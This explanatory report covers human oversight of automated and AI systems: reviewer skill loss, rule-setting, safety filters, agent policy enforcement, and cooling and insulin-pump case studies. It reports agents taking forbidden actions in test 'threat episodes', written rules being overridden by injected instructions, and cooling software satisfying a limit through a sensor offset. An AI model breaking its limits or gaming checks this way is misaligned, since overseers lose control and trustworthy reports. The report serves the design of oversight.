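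Bainbridge also argued that if designers can fully specify a decision, a computer can make it faster and weigh more factors than a person can, so nobody can check in real time that it is following its rules. A person can only judge whether the results seem acceptable. But if the company bought the computer because human judgement was not good enough, it is unclear why anyone should prefer the person's opinion. She called this monitoring "an impossible task". People above the loop avoid part of this problem because they can wait for outcomes. The finance director can find out that a supplier never received its money without repeating the software's matching of 8,000 invoices.

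The best-known recent figures on skill loss come from a Polish study by Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), which measured how often doctors found adenomas, growths that can become cancer, during colonoscopies without AI. The Decoder reports that the study covered 1,443 of these colonoscopies by 19 experienced doctors at four centres, before and after AI assistance became routine there. The detection rate fell from 28.4% to 22.4%. According to HMP Global Learning Network, the 95% confidence interval for the fall is 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points, so the true effect could be quite small or very large.

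This was an observational study of one AI system, and something else may have changed at the centres in the same period. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, warned in Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025) against concluding that AI alone caused the decline.

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, apply Bainbridge's argument to AI agents and sum it up as "oversight degrades the overseer". They add that developers often train models on human approval. If tired reviewers approve whatever reads fluently, training may reward confident summaries that are easy to skim, which would make the next reviewer's job even harder. They present this loop as a possibility and have not measured it.

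Their slogan goes somewhat further than the evidence. The Polish doctors used AI while carrying out the examinations themselves, which differs from supervising a machine that does the whole job. *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop* (Spatola, 2026) reports an experiment closer to supervision, in which people came to rely more on systems that gave direct answers and then became worse at spotting even obvious errors. The article gives no figures. In *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) complain that most research on oversight either uses artificial checking tasks or is largely conceptual. Little is known about how fast supervisors lose their skills at work.

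Mitchell and colleagues would keep human reviewers, but give them breaks, rotate them between tasks, have them practice regularly without AI, and ask them to record their own view before seeing the AI's output. They would also plant known errors in that output and send reviewers who miss them for rest or retraining. Bainbridge had warned against artificially raising the rate of computer failure to keep operators alert, because operators would stop trusting the system. Planted errors might avoid this problem if they are few and reviewers know that some errors are planted, but somebody would have to test that.

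Mitchell and colleagues also answer two objections to their view. The first is that people may adapt to agents as they did to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns results for someone to evaluate, while an agent takes actions that someone must authorise as a plan unfolds. The second is that better displays may solve the problem. They agree that displays help but doubt that they are enough. An experiment in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) supports this doubt. A new interface that spelled out the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions helped participants find errors faster and made them more confident, but had no meaningful effect on their accuracy.

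### Whether rules are a better use of judgement

The arguments so far count against relying on people to review actions one by one, but they don't show that people write good rules. Bainbridge gives some reason to think they can, because she ends by saying that people can be impressive problem solvers when they aren't under time pressure and are less effective when they are. The finance director can take a week over a rule, ask the clerk what she thinks of it and try it on last year's invoices.

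A rule also applies to every action. Suppose 1% of the payments firm's 50,000 daily actions, or 500, are wrong. If the 52 reviewers caught errors as often as Dratsch's most experienced radiologists did, they would stop about 228 of them. A new rule that prevented half the errors would stop 250 without anyone having to read them. The radiologists' rate comes from a very different task, so these figures only show how to make the comparison. To be the better choice, a rule has to prevent a larger share of errors than reviewers would catch, or a similar share for much less work.

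A bad rule affects just as many decisions. If a rule wrongly approves a type of payment that makes up 2% of the total, the firm makes 1,000 bad payments a day, and about 20,000 before the next monthly review. Bainbridge warned that designers' errors can be a major source of operating problems, though she had no reliable figures because people who collected them were reluctant to publish. Crootof and colleagues point out that programmers have to make many choices to turn even a seemingly simple rule, such as a speed limit, into code.

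Rule-writers also need to know what a correct result looks like. They usually do for an invoice, but Relins and Birks (2026), in *Why Public Service AI Governance Frameworks Risk Failing*, a preprint on policing, argue that no settled standard exists for open-ended text, such as an AI system's summary of a witness statement. Every sentence in the summary can be true while an omission misleads the officer who reads it. Relins and Birks think human review fails for such systems, and they want police forces to pause operational use until better evidence exists. They don't recommend moving people above the loop. The failure of review is as good a reason not to use a system as to govern it by rules, but the four premises leave out the option of not using it.

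Removing people from individual decisions also has a drawback. *The ironies of human factors* (2025) argues that specialists treat the variability of human performance as a liability to control, when it is an indispensable asset. An experiment that counts how often people accept wrong advice will record their lapses, but it will miss useful things they do that no rule requires, such as a clerk ringing a supplier because a familiar name is misspelt. A firm that removes the clerk saves her wages but loses those calls, and may never learn how many she made.

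### Slowing the machine, or approving less

The premise that AI systems act too fast for people to approve each decision often depends on a judgment about how much speed is worth, because a company can make the system wait. Crootof and colleagues observe that American regulators could require a person to sign off on every stock trade, so letting trading run at machine speed is a policy choice. Bainbridge thought that if a person must monitor the details of a computer's decisions, the computer has to use methods and work at a rate that the person can follow, even when this is technically less efficient.

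Some processes can't be slowed down for human review. Bainbridge gives the example of nuclear reactor failures that develop within a few seconds, where only a reliable automatic response will do. She adds that if engineers can't provide one and the cost of failure is unacceptable, nobody should build the plant. Slowing the machine also doesn't cure automation bias, because reviewers who have time to use their judgement may still not use it.

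A more modest proposal keeps human approval only for risky actions. The Cipher Brief piece calls for different rules for reversible actions, such as patching an isolated computer, and irreversible ones, such as authorising a lethal strike. This amends the argument more than it refutes it, because people above the loop can write such actions into the escalation rule.

Selecting cases for human review by the size of the possible harm is the safer default, with the software's flags as an addition. A rule that sends a clerk every payment above £10,000 works even if the software cannot tell which payments are wrong, whereas a rule that sends only suspicious payments depends on the software detecting its own mistakes. Relying on flags alone also encourages what *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* calls omission errors, where people fail to act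 because the AI did not prompt them.

### Pressure from rivals

Competition is another argument for removing people from individual decisions. It is clearest in cyber defence, where defenders try to patch software flaws before attackers use them. The Cipher Brief piece cites the Zero Day Clock, which tracks the average time between the disclosure of a flaw and the first observed attack that uses it. That average fell below a year around 2021, below a month in 2025 and below a day by 2026. The tracker projects that it will fall to one minute by 2028. The piece argues that defenders lose if they send each patch to a person for approval while attackers let their machines act alone.

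This explains why organisations feel pressure to drop approval, but it doesn't show that doing so is safe. The figures measure how fast attackers move, not how often an unreviewed patch breaks a working system or opens a new flaw. A defender who takes weeks to install approved patches would also gain little from skipping approval. According to the piece itself, nobody has yet produced the evidence needed to trust most of the autonomous systems that armed forces are fielding or considering.

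Competition can make everyone act faster without making anyone better off. Crootof and colleagues cite economists who describe high-frequency trading as a "socially wasteful arms race for speed". A trader who slows down alone loses money to the others, but a regulator who slows them all down may do the public very little harm. Defenders have a stronger case for automation than traders do, because they can't get attackers to agree to a speed limit. That case covers only actions that have to beat an attacker, so it doesn't justify a firm's automatic supplier payments, which don't have that urgency.

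### Rule-setters who no longer know the work

The evidence on skill loss also applies to the people who write the rules. In 1983, Bainbridge worried that automated plants were relying on the skills of former manual operators, which later generations could not be expected to have. The supervisor whom an operator calls for help loses the same skills unless she practises. A finance director who spent ten years paying invoices knows which rules suppliers will try to get round, but her successor may have seen only monthly reports and so lack that knowledge.

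The usual remedy is practice. Airlines encourage pilots to fly by hand occasionally, and Bainbridge suggested giving operators manual control for a short period in each shift, or time on a simulator where that was impractical. The director could process 40 invoices herself before each monthly review, which would take 20 minutes at 30 seconds each. She should choose them at random and decide each one before she sees what the software did, because otherwise she would only be practising agreeing with it.

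## How objectives and limits are set and enforced

Because people above the loop control a system only through its settings, a machine has to enforce those settings each time the system acts.

For example, an AI controller might run a battery on the electricity grid, buying electricity when the price is low and selling it when the price is high. Every five minutes it decides whether to buy, sell or wait, which comes to 288 decisions a day. Suppose the battery can store 10 megawatt-hours (MWh) and charge or discharge at up to 2.4 megawatts (MW), so five minutes at full power moves 0.2 MWh. An asset manager at the company that owns the battery is above the loop.

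### The battery's settings

The manager starts with an objective that the controller can measure in every cycle. Trading revenue is suitable because the controller can get the figures from the meter and the market. It would have no way to measure an objective such as "Be useful to the grid".

Revenue does not account for the wear caused by charging and discharging a battery, however. Chen, Kuo and Ou (2026), in *Cost-Aware Reinforcement Learning with Action Masking and Projection*, simulated a battery of similar size using New York electricity prices from 2020. They deducted $10 from each controller's earnings for every MWh it moved, as a rough stand-in for wear. A controller that planned for revenue alone lost about $400 per fortnight in a normal market and $686 when prices varied less. One that included the deduction in its plans made $37 and $23 respectively. In the flatter market, it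 moved under 3 MWh a fortnight, while the revenue-only controller moved 77 MWh. Nobody has checked the $10 figure against real ageing, but the comparison suggests that most of the extra trades were not worth making.

The manager can put a price on wear, as Chen and colleagues did, or cap it. If she prices it, the controller can wear the battery out faster whenever the market pays enough. Chen and colleagues also priced heat, deducting $100 from their learned controller's reward for each degree above 45 °C. An hour of selling at 2.5 MW and $210 per MWh would earn $500 after wear, enough to offset the penalty for five degrees of overheating. Pricing a harm makes sense only if the company is willing to trade it for money, and otherwise a limit is better. The manager chooses to cap wear.

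Her limits cover the battery's state (its charge), its actions (power), rates (how quickly the power changes) and money (the prices it accepts):

| Setting | Value | Who may change it |
|---|---|---|
| Objective | Trading revenue | Asset manager |
| Charge | Between 1 and 9 MWh | Manager and battery engineer together |
| Power | At most 2.4 MW in or out | Manager and battery engineer together |
| Rate | Power changes by at most 1.2 MW per cycle | Grid operator, by contract |
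| Wear | At most 16 MWh a day, counting both directions | Manager and battery engineer together |
| Price | Never buy above £70 or sell below £80 per MWh | Duty trader, by up to £10 |
| Escalation | If the price reading is below −£50 or above £1,000, wait for the duty trader | Asset manager |
| Fallback | If two charge readings differ by more than 0.3 MWh, or data stop arriving, bring power to zero and wait for an engineer | Manager and battery engineer together |

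The wear cap allows one full charge and discharge a day within the permitted range. Together with the price limit, it should also keep daily spending to £840 or less, because purchases can't exceed 12 MWh a day, even if the battery starts empty and ends full.

Like the £10,000 threshold for the clerk's payments, the price range triggers an escalation even if the controller has not detected a problem. The manager must also choose what the battery does while the trader decides how to respond. Here it stays idle, which costs the company some revenue but harms nothing. A system that keeps a patient breathing would need a different default.

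*Towards Safe World Models* (2026) notes that switching control away from a learned system requires a trusted backup as well as a condition for switching to it. The backup should depend on less information than the controller it replaces. Bringing the power to zero works here because it can be done without knowing the true charge.

As the last column of the table shows, the trader has some freedom over prices but none over the battery's physical limits. The controller may not change any setting. *Trustworthy Orchestration Artificial Intelligence by the Ten Criteria with Control-Plane Governance* (Kang, Yang and Amin, 2025) calls for every update to have a version number and a way to reverse it. If the trader's new price limit loses money on Tuesday, the manager can then find that update and restore Monday's limit.

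A company may also want to relax limits as its trust in a system grows. *Beyond Human in the Loop*, a blog post from the networking company Extreme Networks, proposes widening a system's autonomy only after it has consistently kept within its existing limits. This is sensible, but after six quiet months the manager still knows little about how the controller will behave in a price spike.

### Average limits and hard limits

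Researchers often express the problem of pursuing an objective within limits as constrained optimisation. Achiam, Held and colleagues (2017), in *Constrained Policy Optimization*, use a standard version for reinforcement learning, in which the system looks for a policy π (its rule for choosing actions) that solves:

maximise E[Σ γᵗ r(sₜ, aₜ)] over π

subject to E[Σ γᵗ c(sₜ, aₜ)] ≤ d

Here r is the reward for taking action aₜ in state sₜ, c is the cost of that action, and d is the bound on total cost. E is the expected value, or the average over many possible runs. The discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, gives later cycles less weight. Achiam and colleagues argue that it can be easier to specify a reward and constraints separately than to design a single reward that produces all the desired behaviour.

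The E in the second line makes this an average limit. Suppose c is 1 in any cycle when the battery's charge is below 1 MWh and 0 otherwise, and the company counts all cycles equally. If the limit allows breaches in 5% of cycles, that is an average of 0.05 × 288 = 14.4 breaches a day. These can be consecutive, so the battery could spend 72 minutes below its minimum every evening. If the company averages over a year, the battery could stay below its minimum for 18 days in a row and still comply, provided there were no other breaches that year.

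A hard limit removes the average:

c(sₜ, aₜ) ≤ 0 at every step t

When a limit must hold at every moment, good behaviour in the morning cannot make up for a breach in the evening. A constraint on the average is weaker. *Safe Score Matching* (2026) points out that even the best solution to the averaged problem can satisfy its constraint while individual runs break the limit. *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) states that its guarantee covers expected cost, so individual runs may still exceed the bound. A manager who reads only that a controller is "safe with high probability" could easily miss this, because the figure may be the probability that the average stays within the limit.

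A limit can also be set as a probability. *Reachability Guarantees for Energy Arbitrage* (2026) considers a battery that must end a period with a minimum charge, and lets the grid's operator set the acceptable risk of missing it. At a 5% risk per day, the battery would miss its target on about 18 days a year. That may be acceptable if other power stations can cover the shortfall, but not if falling below the minimum would destroy the battery's cells.

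A limit on a total can also be hard. The battery's filter counts the MWh moved since midnight and blocks any trade that would take the count past 16. *From Cumulative Constraints to Adaptive Runtime Safety Control for Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning* (Tomashevskiy, 2026) turns the remaining budget into a limit for the next step. In its basic form, the step limit is the remaining budget divided by the number of steps remaining. At midnight this would let the battery move only 16/288, or about 0.056 MWh, per cycle, a little over a quarter of full power. If the battery had not traded by 18:00, the limit would have risen to 16/72, or about 0.22 MWh, enough for full power.

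Spreading a budget out like this makes sense for Tomashevskiy's application, simulated driving, where a burst of risky manoeuvres can kill someone. It makes less sense for wear. A battery is meant to trade heavily when prices are good, so the manager is better off with the simple count.

### How a runtime safety filter works

A runtime safety filter is a separate program that checks each action before it takes effect. The battery's filter works in four steps:

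1. The controller proposes an action, such as selling at 2.4 MW.
2. The filter predicts the battery's charge at the end of the cycle.
3. The filter then predicts whether the fallback could bring the battery to rest from there without breaking a limit.
4. If both predictions are within the limits, the action goes ahead. If not, the filter replaces it with the nearest action that passes.

One evening the battery is already selling at full power when its charge gets low. These cycles ignore energy losses:

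| Time | Charge before (MWh) | Price per MWh | Proposed sale (MW) | Actual sale (MW) | Charge after (MWh) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18:00 | 1.60 | £140 | 2.4 | 2.4 | 1.40 |
| 18:05 | 1.40 | £150 | 2.4 | 2.4 | 1.20 |
| 18:10 | 1.20 | £160 | 2.4 | 1.8 | 1.05 |
| 18:15 | 1.05 | £160 | 2.4 | 0.6 | 1.00 |
| 18:20 | 1.00 | £155 | 2.4 | 0 | 1.00 |

At 18:10, the proposed sale would leave 1.00 MWh, so a check that covered only the next cycle would pass it. But the battery can reduce its power by only 1.2 MW per cycle, so it would have to sell another 0.1 MWh before it could stop, and would end at 0.90 MWh. Selling at 1.8 MW instead uses 0.15 MWh now and 0.05 MWh as its power falls to zero, which leaves the battery at its minimum. The filter costs the company nothing here because the battery still sells everything above the minimum and the price is the same in both cycles.

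Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, make the same point with a car heading for a cliff, which has to brake long before it reaches the edge. Their "shield" starts from rules in temporal logic, a notation for statements about what must hold over time, such as "whenever a valve is opened, it stays open for at least three seconds". Their method combines these rules with a simplified model of the environment and treats the problem as a game between the system and its environment. A state counts as safe only if the system can keep following the rules from there whatever the environment does next. The shield interferes as little as possible. It can either give the learner a list of safe actions or correct the learner's choice if it is unsafe.

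Chen and colleagues built both kinds of check into their battery and then removed them to test their effect. In the flatter market, each trained controller made 6,720 hourly decisions. Without the list of allowed actions, about 2,260 of its requests, a third of the total, were infeasible, and the correcting layer caught all of them. The power changed too fast about 23 times with neither check in place, and never with both. The controllers had evidently not learned to keep within the limits on their own, and a company that tested only the complete system would not find out how much they relied on the checks.

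Control barrier functions come from control theory and suit quantities that change smoothly. Ames, Coogan and colleagues (2019), in *Control Barrier Functions*, describe the safe states as those where some function h(x) is at least zero. For the battery's minimum charge, h is the charge minus 1 MWh. An action u is acceptable if

ḣ(x, u) ≥ −α(h(x))

where ḣ is the rate at which h changes and α is an increasing function with α(0) = 0. In words, the system may approach the edge of the safe set, but it has to slow down as it gets closer and stop when it arrives. If the manager sets α(h) = 6h, the battery may sell at up to 2.4 MW with 1.4 MWh in store, 1.2 MW with 1.2 MWh and 0.6 MW with 1.1 MWh. Each five-minute cycle uses at most half of what remains above the minimum, so the charge never falls below it. When the controller proposes too much, the filter picks the acceptable action closest to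 the proposal.

*Adaptive Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning under Hidden-Parameter Dynamics Shifts* (2025) notes that a suitable h is often hard to find for a more complicated machine. This is one reason to build a filter around a known fallback, like the battery's. In *Backup-Based Safety Filters*, Kim, Menon and colleagues (2026) compare three such designs and identify a common source of excess caution. The filters check whether the fallback would be safe, but often it matters instead whether carrying on would be safe. For example, a delivery robot might approach a narrow doorway where it must not stop. Model predictive shielding checks only whether the robot could switch to its fallback after the next step, so it may prevent the robot from entering. Another method, gatekeeper, also considers switching later, so it can let the robot through if the robot could stop safely on the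 far side.

*Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (Oh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) proves that safety filters need not make systems perform worse, which engineers have long worried about. The proof assumes a perfect filter, which replaces every unsafe action with a safe one and leaves safe actions unchanged. A system that trains with such a filter can eventually perform as well as the best possible safe system.

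They also tested imperfect filters on a simulated car with two tasks. A filter that simulated the fallback before each action had no violations in five training runs per task. A filter that used a neural network's estimate of safety allowed some violations, but fewer than either unfiltered method, one of which was Achiam and colleagues' constrained optimisation. Both filtered cars ended up performing at least as well as the unfiltered ones. The filter with no violations benefited from the car always being safe once it stops, which is not true of many systems.

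### An escalation and a fallback

At 07:30 the next morning the battery is idle with 5 MWh stored. Electricity costs £300 per MWh, but a fault in the data feed adds a minus sign, and the controller reads −£300. The market appears to be paying people to take electricity, so the controller proposes to charge.

The charge and power limits allow the purchase, and so does the rule against buying above £70, because the filter reads the same faulty feed. The escalation rule stops it because −£300 is outside the expected range. The battery stays idle, and the duty trader receives a message with the reading, the proposed action and the last hour of prices. Within fifteen minutes she checks the exchange's website, refuses the purchase and reports the fault.

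Without the escalation rule, the battery would have spent £150 in those fifteen minutes and £1,200 by the time it was full. The manager's £840 daily cap would not have limited the spending, because it relied on the price being right. But if the negative price had been real, the delay from escalating would have lost the company £150 in payments and half a MWh of free electricity. A trigger that fired on 5% of cycles would send the trader 14 messages a day, and she might soon approve them without looking.

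The fallback comes into use at 13:20 that afternoon, when the battery is charging at full power and its main sensor reads 6.0 MWh. A second estimate, based on the energy that has gone in and out since midnight, gives 6.5 MWh. The difference exceeds 0.3 MWh, so the filter overrides the controller's proposal to keep charging. It lowers the power to 1.2 MW for one cycle and then to zero. Even if the higher figure is right, the battery stops at 6.6 MWh, far below its maximum. Nobody has to approve this, and the battery stays idle until an engineer finds out which reading was wrong.

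### What the guarantee depends on

Safety filters offer different kinds of guarantees, so *Towards Safe World Models* warns against calling them all "safe" without qualification. Some guarantees are proofs about a simplified model, some allow for disturbances up to a stated size, and others rest on tests with real hardware. The proofs apply only where their assumptions hold.

The filter's model has to be correct. Suppose the battery delivers only 90% of the energy it draws from its cells, and the filter's model does not include this loss. On the evening in the table, the battery would then have about 1.01 MWh left at 18:15. It would be selling so fast that even the steepest permitted cut in power would take it to 0.98 MWh, so the filter would have no safe action to choose. Tomashevskiy states that the guarantee assumes that a safe fallback exists in every state the system meets and that the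 estimated cost of each action is accurate. In four simulated driving tasks, the filter reduced the average collision rate from 8.2% to 0.7%.

The filter also needs accurate data. *Towards Safe World Models* points out that if a filter and a planner share a corrupted camera stream or map, both can fail together, as the battery's price limit did. Separate sensors and a safety margin both help. The battery's two readings may differ by 0.3 MWh before the fallback starts, so a battery that appears to hold 1.0 MWh might hold only 0.7 MWh. If damage begins at 0.5 MWh, a minimum of 1.0 MWh leaves room for the error. Ames and colleagues acknowledge that noise and modelling errors may push a real system out of its safe set. Their method then steers the system back, which is useful for a drifting robot but doesn't help when the first breach causes the damage.

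Finally, the limits have to cover the harm they are meant to prevent. A battery can overheat while its charge, power and daily wear are all within bounds. Chen and colleagues enforced limits on charge and on changes in power, but only monitored temperature and voltage in their simulation. They recorded no breaches of either and declined to call that a safety guarantee. The manager's table has no temperature limit, so her filter could keep the battery within every limit while the cells overheated. Poorly chosen objectives can cause harm in a similar way.

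### Limits in ordinary language

Suppose the company replaces the controller with an AI agent built on a language model, and the manager writes its instructions in English: "Keep a sensible reserve, avoid unnecessary wear, and don't sell too cheaply." At 18:10, with 1.2 MWh in store and the price at £160, the agent has to decide what reserve is sensible and whether this price makes the wear necessary. It might sell today and keep the energy tomorrow in identical conditions.

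Including numbers in a written limit makes it more precise, but the agent may still have room to interpret it. "Keep at least 1 MWh, except in an emergency" leaves the agent to decide what counts as an emergency. A high price often means that electricity is scarce, so an agent could classify the scarcity as an emergency and empty the battery when doing so is most profitable. In code, the rule is charge ≥ 1.0, which the agent can't bypass by reinterpreting it.

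*From Alignment to Access Control* (2026) calls rules that exist only in an agent's instructions "Pretty Please" policies. It recommends hard enforcement wherever people can define a rule precisely, partly because attackers can covertly insert instructions that override the written rules.

Written rules do have some effect. *AgentPolicyForge* (2026) tested the language model Claude Sonnet 5 in "threat episodes". Without the rules, the model took forbidden actions in over 98% of them. With the rules in its instructions, it did so in between 13% and 15%. Adding a separate model, trained to check each action against the rules, reduced the rate to about 8%. These episodes are presumably harder than ordinary work, so the rates do not predict how often an agent would break a rule in normal use. Even so, 8% is far too high for a limit that must hold every time.

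Coded checks can run fast enough for most loops. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) translated customer-service rules, such as those on refunds and cancellations, into formal logic. With 32 agents running at once, a typical check took less than a millisecond. *NOMOS* (2026) compiles written rules into checks that run in microseconds. It relies only on facts from users and from the tools the agent has used, so an agent could not get a payment through by claiming that the customer had agreed to it. In tests reported in *Reason Less, Verify More* (2026), a few small checks in ordinary code improved both rule-keeping and the share of tasks the agent completed.

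Writing a rule as code moves the interpretation to an earlier stage, because somebody still has to decide what number "sensible reserve" means. *PolicyGuard* (2026) notes that uncertainty about a rule's meaning affects compiled rules as well as those a model interprets on the spot. *ActPlane* (2026) shows that many violations can go undetected after an AI agent translates written rules into the form each enforcement system requires. ActPlane's own system, which works at the level of the computer's operating system, detected 77% of violations, while three alternatives detected only 34% to 40%. One of those alternatives was plain pattern matching, which is as rigid as code can be but is reliable only for the cases its author thought to cover.

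A coded check can also receive unreliable information. *VeriGuard* (2025) verifies the code of its checks before use, but in its experiments a language model fills in the values that the code examines. If that model reported the battery's charge as 1.9 MWh when it was 0.9 MWh, a correct check would still approve the sale.

Some of what the manager wants can never be written as code, such as "don't do anything that would damage our relationship with the grid operator". She can code the parts she can define, such as the limit on how fast the power changes, and list situations where the agent must ask her first. If the operator calls during a shortage and asks for the battery's last megawatt-hour, the coded minimum will prevent the agent from supplying it. She and the engineer then have to decide whether to lower the minimum.

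## Where the arrangement works

The battery and its manager are invented, but people already govern cooling plants, insulin pumps and parts of some mobile networks in much the same way. People set the goals and limits, and the systems run their own loops. The evidence for these systems is uneven. Medical researchers have tested insulin pumps in randomised trials, but the developers of the cooling software measured its results themselves, and most figures on networks come from companies that run or sell the systems.

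### Cooling plants

Large buildings and data centres often use chilled water for cooling. A chiller takes heat out of the water, and a cooling tower releases the heat outdoors. Choosing the water temperatures, flow rates and number of machines is hard because the machines affect one another. If the tower works harder, for example, it uses more power but the chiller needs less.

In 2016 Google and its AI laboratory DeepMind built software that recommended settings for Google's data centres. Staff decided whether to apply them, so they were in the loop. MIT Technology Review's *Google just gave control over data center cooling to an AI* (2018) reported energy savings of around 40% in those cooling systems. But *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control* (Gamble and Gao, 2018) reported that the staff complained that applying the recommendations took too much effort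 and supervision, and asked whether the software could make the same savings without their involvement.

Google then let the software apply its own settings at several data centres. Every five minutes it reads thousands of sensors, predicts how different combinations of settings would affect energy use, and picks the one that should use the least energy within a set of safety limits. A person could easily approve one such change, but the changes continue day and night, as the battery's trades do.

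The operators write a list of limits, and the software checks each action it chooses against that list. The on-site control system then checks the action against its own limits before anything changes. The software also discards actions whose effects it can't predict with confidence. If the software breaks a limit anyway, the plant switches automatically to a neutral state. Operators can return to ordinary rule-based control at any time.

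Gamble and Gao report savings of 12% at launch and around 30% nine months later. These are Google's own figures, and they compare the data centres with their past performance, not with similar sites that ran without the AI at the same time. Averaging over twelve months should remove most of the effect of the seasons, but not the effect of a change such as a new chiller. The saving is smaller than the 40% reported for the recommendations. That may be because Google restricted the autonomous system to a narrower range, though the two figures may also have different baselines.

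Later trials provide better evidence. Luo, Paduraru and colleagues worked with the building-controls company Trane to adapt the method for two cooling plants outside Google (*Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning*, 2022). One plant served several buildings on a university campus, and the other served a complex with shops, restaurants, flats and a clinic. Both already had a controller that followed fixed rules.

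The new software chose 12 settings every five minutes, such as water temperatures and the number of pumps to run, and had about a minute to do it:

1. It generated up to 100,000 combinations of settings that satisfied the limits on its actions.
2. Ten neural networks predicted how much energy each combination would use over the next 15 minutes, and what the sensors would read.
3. It discarded any combination that might break a limit on those readings, leaving a wider margin where the ten networks disagreed.
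4. It usually picked the combination with the best energy forecast. In 5% of cycles it tried a promising but less certain one, so that it could learn from the result.

Trane and the building managers set 59 limits on the software's actions and 24 on the sensor readings. The software could guarantee that it met the action limits, because it chose the actions. It could meet the sensor limits only if its predictions were right, since the readings also depended on things like the weather. It met the sensor limits most of the time, about as reliably as the old controller.

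When no combination passed, or the software broke a limit by more than the permitted amount, the plant automatically went back to the fixed rules. Trane then had to flip a switch by hand before the software could resume control.

To measure the savings, Luo and colleagues alternated daily between the AI and the old controller for three months at each site. They excluded the first two hours after each handover and compared only hours with similar outdoor temperatures and cooling demand. The AI used 9% less energy on the campus and 13% less at the mixed-use complex. The old controller was a fair baseline because engineers had tuned it before the trial. However, the trials ran between the hottest and coldest parts of the year, and the AI saved less in hot weather under heavy load, so the full-year saving could differ.

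Getting the limits right took a lot of work. Building managers could tell whether a situation was acceptable, but they had never had to list every unacceptable situation in advance. Some of their limits conflicted and left the software with no permitted action. The team found other problematic limits by comparing the AI's decisions with those of the old controller, which sometimes did things the AI was forbidden to do. Trane and the team then relaxed those limits. Someone who reviewed only the monthly energy bill would probably have missed these problems.

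The software also learned to work around a faulty sensor. The sensors inside the chillers read 2 °F higher than the one on the shared pipe, where a limit of 45 °F applied. The software therefore set the chillers to 47 °F, and the shared pipe reached 45 °F. Luo and colleagues count this as an improvement, which it is if the sensor on the shared pipe was accurate. If that sensor read low, the building received warmer water than its managers wanted while the software appeared to be within its limit.

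It is hard to tell how far this technology has spread. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) still relies on these two trials as its evidence for reinforcement learning in commercial cooling, and it distinguishes them from a broad, lasting rollout. It excludes Google's data centres for lack of a public primary source showing that they run on reinforcement learning rather than predictive control. Luo and colleagues, several of whom worked at Google, describe the data-centre algorithm as similar to their own. Operators set limits either way, so the label makes little difference to them. A bigger problem is that Google's 30% figure dates from 2018, which makes it weak evidence about what data centres run now.

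### Insulin pumps

People with type 1 diabetes need insulin from outside the body to control their blood glucose, and too much or too little can kill them. Too much causes hypoglycaemia (low glucose), which can leave a person unconscious, and too little can lead to ketoacidosis, in which acids build up in the blood.

An automated insulin delivery system consists of a glucose sensor, a pump and an algorithm that adjusts the dose. Tandem Diabetes Care's Control-IQ is one of the best studied. It raises or lowers background insulin as the sensor readings change, adds correction doses when glucose is high, and has a separate safety module to prevent low glucose. Its sensor takes a reading about every five minutes. *One Year Real-World Use of the Control-IQ Advanced Hybrid Closed-Loop Technology* analysed nearly a billion data points from more than 9,000 people over a year.

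According to *Review of Automated Insulin Delivery Systems for Type 1 Diabetes*, patients can still program their background rates and their doses for meals and corrections, and switch on modes for exercise and sleep. In practice they work out many of these settings with a clinician. A patient who enters a meal dose is in the loop for that dose, and above the loop for the many small adjustments the pump makes before the next meal. The algorithm's designers made other choices for her, such as having it work harder overnight so that she wakes with near-normal glucose.

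In *Six-Month Randomized, Multicenter Trial of Closed-Loop Control in Type 1 Diabetes*, Brown, Kovatchev and colleagues (2019) tested Control-IQ in a trial of 168 people aged 14 to 71 at seven American university centres. They randomly assigned 112 to Control-IQ and 56 to a pump and sensor without the automatic adjustment. The main outcome was time in range, the share of the day that a patient's glucose is between 70 and 180 milligrams per decilitre (3.9 to 10.0 millimoles per litre).

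| Over six months | Control-IQ | Comparison group |
|---|---|---|
| Time in range | 71% | 59% |
| Time in range, midnight to 6 a.m. | 76% | 59% |
| Time below 70 mg/dL | 1.6% | 2.3% |
| Glycated haemoglobin at the end | 7.06% | 7.39% |
| People with severe hypoglycaemia | 0 | 0 |
| People with ketoacidosis | 1 | 0 |

Before the trial, the Control-IQ group had spent 61% of the time in range and the comparison group 59%. After adjusting for this and other differences, Brown and colleagues put the benefit at 11 percentage points (95% confidence interval 9 to 14), or about 2.6 more hours in range each day. Glycated haemoglobin, a blood measure of average glucose over the previous few months, also improved. This is useful confirmation because a laboratory measures it independently of the pump's sensor.

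The benefit was largest at five in the morning. Brown and colleagues attribute the night-time pattern to the algorithm's more aggressive target in the second half of the night. People also don't eat while they sleep, which probably helps.

Everyone finished the trial, which is unusual over six months, but the participants weren't typical patients, since most already used a pump and a glucose sensor. They all knew which treatment they were getting. A US government institute paid for the trial. Tandem supplied the devices and reviewed the manuscript, and several of the researchers had financial ties to device makers. Some pumps available by then could suspend insulin when they predicted low glucose, but the comparison pumps lacked this feature. Control-IQ might have reduced low glucose by less in a comparison with pumps that had the feature.

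In March 2019 the researchers found a software error in Control-IQ that could wrongly stop insulin for up to several hours, or give a wrong dose when delivery restarted. They suspended Control-IQ for the 33 affected patients, who went back to running their pumps without it for up to four weeks, until an update was ready. The error caused no serious harm.

The other failures were mechanical. A pump delivers insulin through an infusion set, a thin tube that ends under the skin, and if the tube fails, the pump's algorithm can keep directing doses that never reach the body. Such failures caused the one case of ketoacidosis and almost all of the 13 milder episodes of high glucose or ketones among Control-IQ users. The comparison group had two such episodes. Brown and colleagues suspect that stricter reporting rules for the experimental pump explain much of the gap, since the Control-IQ group did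 not have more days with raised ketones. Device problems of all kinds, mostly lost connections, occurred about once every 148 days of use.

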